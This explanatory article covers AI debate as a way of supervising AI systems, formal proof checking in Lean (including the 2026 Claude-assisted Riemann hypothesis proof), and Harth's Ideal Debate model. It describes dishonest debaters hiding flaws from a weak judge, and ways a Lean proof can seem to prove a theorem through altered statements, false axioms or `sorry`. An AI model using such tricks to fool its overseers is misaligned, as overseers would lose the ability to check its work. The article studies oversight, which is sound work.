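# How claims and inferential steps are checked in AI debate: verifying long arguments

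## What a debate asks a judge to check

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question, and a judge weaker than either of them decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers reward a system for winning debates, and if honest arguments win, the system should learn to argue honestly.

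The case for debate is easiest to see with long documents. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right in the judgment of people. But it would be too expensive to have experts read an entire contract each time the system needs one piece of feedback. In a debate, an opponent points to the passage it considers wrong, and the judge checks that passage. Much of the theory of debate concerns when checking one passage can justify trust in all the others.

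### The rules of the game

Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for instance the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so neither debater gains by ignoring the other's errors. After training, developers can use the answer without running the debate.

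The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Neither debater has had to list Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. If Alice had dropped the passport argument and switched to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. The game assumes that debaters make their best argument the first time, although people discussing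 a real holiday do change their minds.

### A proof thousands of pages long

Now suppose the dispute is about a mathematical proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof first goes wrong at Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so the debate has to continue until the two sides disagree about a single inference simple enough for the judge to check.

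Irving and colleagues give an example of such an inference from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The premises are that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The conclusion is that this free functor is unique. If the debaters agree on the three premises and Alice denies the conclusion, a judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that the conclusion follows and rule against Alice.

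The judge in this story has checked only an inferential step. A mathematician would object to the third premise, since left adjoints are unique only up to isomorphism (any two are interchangeable but not necessarily identical). This objection doesn't affect the verdict as long as both debaters accept the premise.

Alice cannot save her case by moving her objection to another page, because by naming the *first* mistake she conceded everything before it. Irving and colleagues found some evidence that this kind of commitment matters. In their one experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal a total of six pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge was right 88.9% of the time when the lying program had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time when it could adapt the lie during the game. With six random pixels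 and no debate, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. The gap between the first two figures is large, though a digit game is very different from a proof.

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues raise several doubts about the long-proof example. People may be bad at checking logical steps full of words they do not understand, and a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw the other debater misses. The length of the debate could also be a problem. Irving and colleagues imagine an exchange of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory that is enough, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the score, but they suspect that real people would do worse under such conditions.

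### Following one path through a tree

An argument tree has the disputed claim at its root. Below it are the subclaims that a debater offers in support, which can have subclaims of their own. The leaves of the tree are the statements that the judge decides directly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) adds an aggregator, a rule fixed in advance that computes whether a claim is true from the truth of its subclaims. The simplest aggregator requires all the subclaims to be true.

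If every claim has *q* subclaims and the tree is *d* levels deep, there are *q*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves, so ten subclaims and six levels make a million. A reader verifying the whole argument would have to check every leaf. In a debate, Alice writes out ten subclaims, Bob picks the one he thinks is false, and Alice supports that one with ten more. After six rounds, the judge checks a single leaf.

Checking one leaf can be enough. Suppose the root claim is false and the aggregator requires every subclaim to be true. Then whatever subclaims Alice writes, at least one is false, and Bob picks it. The same thing happens at each level below, until Alice is defending a leaf that the judge can see is false. If the root claim is true, Alice can offer true subclaims at every level, so Bob will reach a true leaf whichever path he takes. This depends on Bob's choices, because if only one leaf in the million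 is false, a judge who picked leaves at random would almost certainly miss it.

The subclaims must also be the right ones, because true statements do not establish a claim that doesn't follow from them. Li and colleagues let the aggregator reject a set of subclaims, in which case the debater who proposed it loses at once. They also require that people can easily verify that the sets the aggregator accepts settle the claim. Their model therefore checks inference too, but it does so through the rules of the game, and the debaters do not argue about it.

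Some arguments look like chains, with no branches to choose between. Irving and colleagues turn a chain into a tree by asking the debater to state what the argument has established at its halfway point, then letting the opponent choose which half to dispute. Repeating this about ten times narrows a chain of a thousand steps to one step.

### Completeness, soundness and the human-judgment oracle

Theorists call the full set of rules for a debate a protocol, and they want it to have two properties. Completeness means that a debater who defends a true claim can win, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that an honest opponent can beat a debater who defends a false claim, whatever that debater does. Neither property is useful alone, because a judge could achieve perfect completeness by accepting every claim or perfect soundness by rejecting every claim.

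In the mathematical version, the judge is a *verifier*, an algorithm that reads the debate and outputs yes or no. Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix two numbers, *c* above one half and *s* below it. The verifier must output yes with probability at least *c* when the claim is true and its defender plays honestly, and with probability at most *s* when the claim is false and the opponent plays honestly. Both bounds must hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict pushes the two probabilities further apart.

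These models represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question from an algorithm and returns one bit, yes or no, in a single step, without showing how the answer was reached. Each query to this oracle stands for putting one question to a person. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the rest of the computation as a plan in ordinary language that someone follows, stopping now and then to ask for a human judgment. In training, a debater that "queries the oracle" is predicting what a person would say, which takes few resources. When the verifier queries it, an actual person has to answer, so protocol designers try to keep the verifier's queries few.

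*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal models of debate treat the human answers as defining what is correct. This simplification affects everything built on these models, because a real judge can carry out a check badly, while the models have no standard outside the human oracle by which its answer could be wrong.

### How far a weak judge can reach

The best-known theorem about debate comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The theorem uses three classes of yes-or-no problems.

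P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Polynomial time is the usual mathematical stand-in for "feasible". NP contains the problems whose yes answers have a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the certificate is hard. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference with a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long, that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could confirm that a trip of that length existed by adding up the distances. Showing that no shorter one existed took researchers another fourteen months, and the full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. Nobody yet knows whether every problem in NP is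 also in P, even after OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a central NP problem, in October 2026.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The algorithm can reuse its memory, so it may take an exponential number of steps. PSPACE contains NP, and theorists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved that it is larger than even P.

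Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*. Alone, *H* can settle the problems in P. If one AI system, Alice, can show it a certificate *x*, *H* can settle the problems in NP, where the answer to a question *q* is yes exactly when *H* accepts (*q*, *x*) for some *x*. If an opponent, Bob, can then reply, the answer is yes when Alice has a statement *x* such that *H* accepts (*q*, *x*, *y*) for every reply *y*, written ∃*x*∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas express exactly the problems in PSPACE.

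A game can settle a formula such as "there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* for which '*x* or *y*' is true and *z* differs from *y*", where each letter stands for true or false. Alice sets *x* to true, Bob sets *y* as he likes, and Alice sets *z* to the opposite of *y*. She always wins this way, so the statement is true. If she had to set *z* before Bob chose *y*, he could always win by making *y* equal to *z*. The judge only has to put the three values into the formula and check whether it comes out true. A formula with a hundred letters has 2<sup>100</sup> possible combinations of values, but the game still takes only a hundred moves and the judge makes only one final check.

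Li and colleagues note that complexity theorists had known since work on "alternating" machines around 1981 that games of this kind capture PSPACE. The new idea in 2018 was to treat the players as AI systems and the referee as a person.

A more natural example is counting the primes below 2<sup>100</sup>. Checking whether one number is prime is quick, but there are about 10<sup>30</sup> numbers to check. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to one that is. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After a hundred rounds, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

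### Debaters without limits

The theorem assumes optimal play, so it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of the range contains the lie, which in general requires him to be able to count the primes himself. Li and colleagues see this as a serious obstacle because finding the flawed subclaim may take far more computation than writing the subclaims down. A debater with limited computing power can then lose despite being right. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

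Irving and colleagues never expected real systems to solve everything in PSPACE and called the result an analogy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) go further and doubt that even a superhuman AI will solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP. They think an AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world. If they are right, nobody will build debaters like those in the theorem, but the theorem still shows that a weak judge does not by itself prevent debate from solving hard problems.

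The 2018 model also assumes that the judge never errs, and Lechner and colleagues show how much the judge's errors can matter. They treat debate as a learning process in which the debaters must work out the right answers from the judge's verdicts. For any constant *d* above one, they construct problems on which a learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but can be forced to make at least on the order of *d* times *k* mistakes if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts.

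When debaters are limited and judges are fallible, it matters exactly what the judge checks. The prime-counting judge checks both an inference, that the counts for two halves add up to the whole, and a fact, whether a particular number is prime. The judge of the long proof checks only an inference and accepts the facts the debaters agree on. What should count as a part of an argument that a debater can challenge, and is "these statements imply that one" such a part? How many parts does a judge have to check before relying on the rest? According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number is tiny for all-powerful debaters, growing only with the logarithm of the question's length, but real debaters are not all-powerful. Should the judge check facts and inferences separately? Someone who knows nothing about functors could then judge the steps while someone else vouched for the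 premises, provided the words meant the same thing to both of them.

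## Axioms, rules and theorems in a machine-checked proof

A formal proof is a finite list of lines that can be checked one by one. Each line must be either an axiom or the result of applying an inference rule to earlier lines, and the last line is the theorem. An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. An inference rule permits a new line once certain other lines have been written. The axioms and rules are the same for every proof in the system, so nobody can add one halfway through an argument.

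### Proving that p implies p

One small system has two axiom schemes, which are patterns that become axioms when someone fills in the letters. The arrow means "implies".

- Scheme 1: A → (B → A)
- Scheme 2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

Under scheme 1, a true statement stays true whatever else one assumes. Under scheme 2, if A guarantees that B implies C, and A guarantees B, then A guarantees C. The system has one inference rule, modus ponens, which derives B from A and A → B.

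The statement p → p looks too obvious to need a proof, but it fits neither pattern, so it takes five lines.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p → ((p → p) → p) | Scheme 1 |
| 2 | (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)) | Scheme 2 |
| 3 | (p → (p → p)) → (p → p) | Modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | p → (p → p) | Scheme 1 |
| 5 | p → p | Modus ponens, lines 4 and 3 |

Line 1 is scheme 1 with p for A and p → p for B. Line 2 is scheme 2 with p for A, p → p for B and p for C. The left half of line 2 is line 1, so modus ponens gives the right half as line 3. Line 4 is scheme 1 with p for both A and B. It matches the left half of line 3, so modus ponens gives the right half as line 5. A person could check this proof without knowing what p stands for or what the arrow means, because checking it only involves comparing the shapes of formulas.

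If we change the last letter of line 4 to q, the line reads p → (p → q) and the check fails there. The line no longer fits scheme 1, which must end with the formula it begins with. It doesn't fit scheme 2, which has a compound formula to the left of its main arrow, because here there is only p. Modus ponens could produce it only from an earlier line with p → (p → q) as its right half, and none of the first three lines has that. The check also fails at line 5, because modus ponens no longer applies to lines 3 and 4.

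Line 5 is still true. A failed check shows that the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, which may be true anyway. Likewise, someone who wrote p → p as line 1 and stopped there would have written a true statement without proving it. A judge who asked only whether each line was true would accept it as a proof.

### What checking costs

If every modus ponens line cites the two lines it uses, the checker compares each line with two axiom patterns or two earlier lines. A proof with twice as many lines of similar length takes about twice as long to check. Without citations, the checker must search the earlier lines, which is slower but still takes polynomial time. Because it can be checked in polynomial time, a formal proof is a certificate of the kind that defines NP, though finding one can be far harder.

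In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that after four years of work, a panel of twelve referees said it was 99% sure the proof was right. Hales then started a project to have a computer check the proof, which ran from January 2003 to August 2014. Most of the work in formal checking has traditionally been translating the proof into a form a computer can check, because someone has to write out every step that a human reader would skip.

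### The Tortoise's notebook

Writing modus ponens down as one more axiom does not remove the need for rules. Lewis Carroll showed why in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", a short dialogue that the journal *Mind* published in 1895.

The Tortoise accepts two premises from a proof in Euclid. The first (A) is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and the second (B) is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise doesn't yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and challenges Achilles to force it to. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it in a notebook, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs another premise (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D too, and Achilles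 is still writing down premises when the narrator returns months later.

The Tortoise accepts every premise but declines to infer Z from them, and adding more premises can't replace that step. The small system above has the same limitation. Without modus ponens, its only theorems are its axioms, which don't include p → p. Adding the scheme A → ((A → B) → B), which expresses modus ponens as a formula, doesn't help, because p → p isn't an instance of it. To prove anything beyond its axioms, a system needs at least one rule that people or machines simply follow.

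Likewise, debaters can treat "A and B imply Z" as one more statement to argue over, but the judge still needs a way to get from the surviving statements to a verdict. In the model of Li and colleagues, the aggregator does this.

### From "B follows from A" to "A implies B"

"B follows from A" means that someone who adds A to the axioms can derive B. "A implies B" is a single formula, A → B, which can appear as a line in a proof. By the deduction theorem for the small system above, B is derivable from A exactly when A → B is provable without assuming A.

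One direction takes a single step: given a proof of A → B, add A and apply modus ponens. For the other direction there is a recipe. Take the derivation of B from A and write "A →" in front of every line. The result has gaps, but each of them can be filled:

- If the old line L was an axiom, write L, then L → (A → L) by scheme 1, and modus ponens gives A → L.
- If the old line was the assumption A, the new line is A → A, and the five-line proof above supplies it.
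- If L came by modus ponens from K and K → L, the new list already contains A → K and A → (K → L). Scheme 2 and two uses of modus ponens give A → L.

The last line is now A → B, and each original line has become at most five lines. The two axiom schemes are exactly the ones this recipe needs.

For example, suppose that p → q and q → r are premises. If we also assume p, two uses of modus ponens give q and then r. The recipe turns this into a derivation of p → r from the two premises alone.

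In a system where the deduction theorem holds, it makes little difference whether an inference is written as a step or as a statement. The theorem doesn't answer Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, though, because both directions use modus ponens. It also depends on the system's other rules. Many systems have a rule called generalisation, which turns a line about *x* into the same line about every *x*. From the assumption that *x* is even, the rule yields "every number is even". But "if *x* is even, then every number is even" is false when *x* is 2, so logicians have to restrict the theorem in these systems. The theorem is even harder to apply to an argument in ordinary language, since nobody has fixed the rules by which one sentence follows from another.

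### How Lean represents a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2015, and mathematicians have since built Mathlib, a large shared library of Lean definitions and theorems.

Programmers sort data into types, such as numbers and text. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a piece of data of that type. The software checks a proof by checking that the data has its declared type. *The Math Is Haunted*, overreacted's introduction for programmers, points out that a Lean theorem closely resembles a function, with a statement such as "2 = 2" in place of the return type.

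An implication A → B is the type of functions that turn any proof of A into a proof of B. *Lean (proof assistant)* illustrates this with the theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p". A proof of "p and q" is a pair of proofs, one of p and one of q, so the theorem's whole proof is a function that takes the pair and returns it in reverse order. The five-line proof of p → p becomes a function that returns whatever it receives. Modus ponens becomes applying a function to an input. The hard half of the deduction theorem becomes the ordinary way of defining a function, which is to assume a proof of A and use it to build a proof of B. The result has type A → B.

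Most people do not write these functions by hand. They write in a more convenient style, and a large program called the elaborator translates their text into Lean's basic language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the translation step by step. Errors the elaborator makes in constructing a proof do not matter much, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof. De Moura noted in *Lean* (2026) that users can also export a proof and check it with other software.

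The kernel sometimes has to calculate as well as compare. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that, to check a proof that 1 + 1 = 2, the kernel works out both sides and confirms that they are the same. A short line can therefore require a long calculation, so a proof's length is only a rough guide to how long it takes to check.

The Lean command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type known to have one, and `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once they are grouped into classes. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks authors to confirm that their proofs use no other axioms. The check is necessary because anyone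 can add an axiom to a Lean file, even a false one, or skip a proof with the word `sorry`, both of which appear in the list.

### What a person still has to read

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, it confirms that the argument establishes the theorem stated in the file. A person still has to read that statement, the definitions it uses and any unusual axioms. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained that people must judge whether the stated theorem is the famous problem it is meant to be.

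The Lean community describes several ways an author can appear to prove a theorem without proving it. The author can define a statement, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and mistake the definition for a proof. They can also give the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` to some other statement, or redefine the natural numbers so that an easy theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how honest authors can go wrong too. It concerns the zeta function, which equals the infinite sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> and so on when the real part of the complex number *s* is greater than 1. For other values of *s* the sum has no finite value, so mathematicians use a method called analytic continuation to extend the function to all of them except 1. The hypothesis is that the extended function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4,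 −6 and so on.

If an author skipped the extension and defined zeta as the infinite sum everywhere, the resulting "Riemann hypothesis" would be false. A Lean function has to return something for every input, and Mathlib assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge. This version of zeta would therefore equal zero at *s* = 3/4, which would disprove the hypothesis in a few lines. If the author instead considered only those *s* for which the sum converges, the statement would be true but easy to prove, because zeta has no zeros there. The kernel would accept both the disproof of the first version and the proof of the second. Mathlib uses the extended function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that formalised the theory of these functions and stated the hypothesis in terms of the extended zeta function.

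Theorems about software require the same care. In one example from de Moura's talk, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't establish that the files get any smaller, because a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it.

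### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). No paper accompanied it. *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge spoke of a written version more than 250,000 pages long, then said three days later that this had been a joke. He also acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

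Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask of any proof "checked in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in a joint statement, "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the statement.

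The statement was the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. To make sure the proof was about the right statement, the communities wrote a separate file that contained only the hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared it with Alpöge's theorem and found them identical.

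For the fourth question, several checkers examined the exported proof, including Lean's own kernel and programs that outsiders wrote in other languages. The export is plain data, which matters because Lean source files can run code while they compile, and malicious code might interfere with a check. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound, which addresses the worry that Lean's logic itself might have a flaw.

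Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to recur in a version written in another language. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That is a strong reason to trust the inferences, but it doesn't help with Buzzard's first question, which people had to answer by reading.

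Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a detailed log of his own checks. One checker, nanoda, checked the entire proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, using 80 parallel threads according to Xataka. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third, lean4lean, at first stopped on five of the 175,187 files because they exceeded its limit on calculation steps, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) noted that his rerun of the full export through Lean's own kernel took longer and was still going on November 22. The proof used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also tested whether other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis could be derived from it, which is a good way to catch a faulty definition.

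Some of the library's five main theorems concern the *generalized* Riemann hypothesis, a name mathematicians use for claims of different breadth. The unwire.hk article *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that these theorems cover a family called Dirichlet L-functions, not the wider classes. A reader would learn this from the theorem statements but could easily miss it in a headline.

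On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, again written by Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, but the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer that already has Mathlib, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Outside volunteers who tried to trim the original by deleting unused code could remove only about 8%. They found that the final argument made up 6.6% of the proof, and the rest built the tools for it. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that crossed file boundaries, and then condensed it again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

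Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also checked the proofs. In "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", he confirmed the original results and then, on November 26, the 76,000-line version. The new versions prove the same five theorems, so anyone who had already studied those statements had no new ones to read, although almost every line of the proof had changed.

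Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. When the compact version appeared, no mathematician had read it through. Rubinstein has written an account of the ideas with help from several AI models. The second version of that account is 265 pages long and still lacks some intermediate results.

### When the code and the claim differ

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because Mathlib already had a statement of it before the proof existed. Where no such statement exists, writing one can take more work than proving it. In 2020 Peter Scholze challenged Lean's users to verify a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The written argument took fewer than ten lines to reduce the theorem to a concrete statement about undergraduate-level objects, and about eight pages to prove that statement. Buzzard (2025) recalled that the community formalised the eight pages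 in six months, then spent more than a year on the ten lines, which relied on concepts that Mathlib did not yet have. Buzzard has long objected to trusting AI with definitions.

Users of the Lean community's chat forum have discussed a partial remedy for altered statements and hidden axioms. Before anyone looks at a proof, someone writes a "challenge file" that contains the statement and imports nothing outside Mathlib. A program then compares the finished proof with the file. This stops an author from changing the statement, but someone still has to write the challenge file correctly.

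A formal proof can also fail to match the paper that comes with it. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. A month later, a team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to what the paper says. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The theorem has probably been proved, but mathematicians had been studying the paper in the mistaken belief that a computer had checked its reasoning.

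An axiom can also fail to match the theorem it is meant to restate. On November 29 the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to further zeta functions. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and relies on exactly three extra axioms, all of which Axiom Math had declared. Each is meant to restate a published theorem, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that someone still has to confirm that they match. Lean has checked the inferences from those axioms to the new result. The remaining task is to compare the axioms with the published theorems, which a number theorist who can read Lean could do without reading the rest of the proof.

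## A model in which an implication is one more statement

Formal proofs have fixed inference rules, but nobody has written down such rules for arguments in ordinary language. Around 2020 Rafael Harth proposed a model of debate that doesn't need them. The debater writes each inference down as a statement, and the opponent can dispute it like any other.

Harth described the model in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, mainly "Idealized Factored Cognition" and "Traversing a Cognition Space". LessWrong's *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Harth wanted to know which questions a debate could settle if the debaters were as capable as possible and the only limit was what the judge could verify.

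### Explanations that include the inference

In Harth's model, an explanation for a statement *s* is a list of statements *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub> followed by one more item, the implication statement "(*s*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *s*<sub>n</sub>) imply *s*". For example, here is an explanation for "the museum is open now":

- *s*<sub>1</sub>: The sign on the door gives the opening hours as ten to five, Tuesday to Sunday.
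- *s*<sub>2</sub>: It is noon on a Tuesday.
- *s*<sub>3</sub>: (*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>) imply that the museum is open now.

Anyone who denies that the museum is open has to reject at least one of these statements. They might have read the sign differently, or think that today is Monday. If they accept both *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, they have to reject *s*<sub>3</sub>, perhaps because the staff are on strike. Someone who accepts all three accepts the premises and that they imply the conclusion, so they cannot consistently deny the conclusion.

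Li and colleagues use an aggregator to decide whether subclaims settle a claim, but Harth leaves that question to the debaters. Harth considered giving the opponent a special move for denying an inference, but rejected the idea because there is no sharp line between implications and other statements.

### The rules of Ideal Debate

Harth calls the game Ideal Debate. Suppose that Alice defends an answer and Bob disputes it.

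1. Alice answers the question and gives an explanation for her answer.
2. Bob points to one item in her latest explanation, which may be the implication statement.
3. Alice either gives an explanation for that item, in which case Bob moves again, or ends the debate.
4. Once Alice ends the debate, the judge tries to verify the item Bob last pointed to. Alice wins if the judge succeeds, and Bob wins otherwise.

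Alice has to end the debate after a finite number of moves. The judge decides whether the item is verified, rather than choosing between "true" and "false", and an unsure judge has not verified it. In Harth's example, the judge is 80% confident, so Bob wins.

Unlike the debaters in Irving and colleagues' game, Bob never makes a statement. This makes the game much easier to analyse, but he can't warn the judge about a trick.

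### Cognition spaces and debate trees

To work out who wins, Harth models what the judge can verify as a cognition space, a pair (*S*<sub>h</sub>, *d*<sub>h</sub>), where *h* is the human judge. *S*<sub>h</sub> is the set of everything the judge would count as a statement, including implications. The function *d*<sub>h</sub> assigns each statement a difficulty, a positive number that measures how hard it is for this judge to verify. A statement can be easy to understand and still have a high difficulty. The scale is arbitrary, so Harth sets the difficulty of the hardest statement the judge can verify to 1.

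Suppose Alice plans all her moves in advance. For every item Bob might point to, she decides whether to stop there or explain it, and which explanation she would give. Harth calls the complete plan a debate tree. Its root is her answer, and each item she is prepared to explain has one explanation below it.

Once Alice has fixed the tree, Bob's choices determine a path from the answer down through a series of explanations to a final statement. The difficulty of a path is the difficulty of its final statement, because the judge checks only that statement. Even a path through forty explanations is easy if its final statement is obvious.

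If Alice is honest and everything she writes is true, Bob can win only by reaching a true statement that the judge can't verify. He therefore takes the most difficult path in her tree. Alice knows this and chooses the tree whose most difficult path is as easy as possible. The difficulty of the statement that reaches the judge is

min<sub>*T*</sub> max<sub>*p* in *T*</sub> *d*<sub>h</sub>(*p*),

where *T* ranges over the debate trees for her answer and *p* over the paths in each tree. Alice wins if this number is at most 1.

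### Two ways to explain that there are infinitely many primes

Suppose the judge remembers some school mathematics and Alice says there are infinitely many prime numbers. Alice could use Euclid's argument or a later one by Euler. The difficulties in this table are invented. *N* is the product of all the primes on some finite list, plus 1.

| Used to explain | Item | Statement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
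| (the answer) | *s*<sub>0</sub> | There are infinitely many primes. | 5 |
| *s*<sub>0</sub>, Euclid's way | *a*<sub>1</sub> | Every finite list of primes leaves out at least one prime. | 3 |
| | *a*<sub>2</sub> | (*a*<sub>1</sub>) implies *s*<sub>0</sub>. | 0.4 |
| *s*<sub>0</sub>, Euler's way | *b*<sub>1</sub> | Adding up 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 and so on, over all the primes, eventually passes any number. | 6 |
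| | *b*<sub>2</sub> | (*b*<sub>1</sub>) implies *s*<sub>0</sub>. | 0.2 |
| *a*<sub>1</sub> | *a*<sub>3</sub> | *N* is greater than 1 and leaves remainder 1 when divided by any prime on the list. | 0.5 |
| | *a*<sub>4</sub> | Every whole number greater than 1 is divisible by some prime. | 0.8 |
| | *a*<sub>5</sub> | (*a*<sub>3</sub>, *a*<sub>4</sub>) imply *a*<sub>1</sub>. | 0.6 |

Euler's implication is the easier of the two because a finite list of fractions has a finite sum. But if Alice stopped after one explanation, Bob would point to *a*<sub>1</sub> or *b*<sub>1</sub> and she would lose either way, so she has to explain further.

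If Alice explains *a*<sub>1</sub> as in the table, Bob can reach *a*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>3</sub>, *a*<sub>4</sub> or *a*<sub>5</sub>. The hardest of these is *a*<sub>4</sub>, so the tree has difficulty 0.8. Suppose even the best explanation of *b*<sub>1</sub> includes a calculus step with difficulty 1.7. Alice chooses Euclid's proof because 0.8 is lower than 1.7. Bob points to *a*<sub>4</sub>, and the judge verifies that every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, without needing to think about *N*.

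With a different judge, *a*<sub>5</sub> might have difficulty 1.3. Alice would then explain this implication too. She could add three statements: if *a*<sub>3</sub> and *a*<sub>4</sub> are true, some prime divides *N*; if *a*<sub>3</sub> is true, no prime on the list divides *N*; and these two statements imply *a*<sub>5</sub>. Every explanation adds a new implication statement, just as every request from the Tortoise adds a new premise, so Alice can safely stop only when the judge finds the newest implication obvious.

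### Keeping details away from the judge

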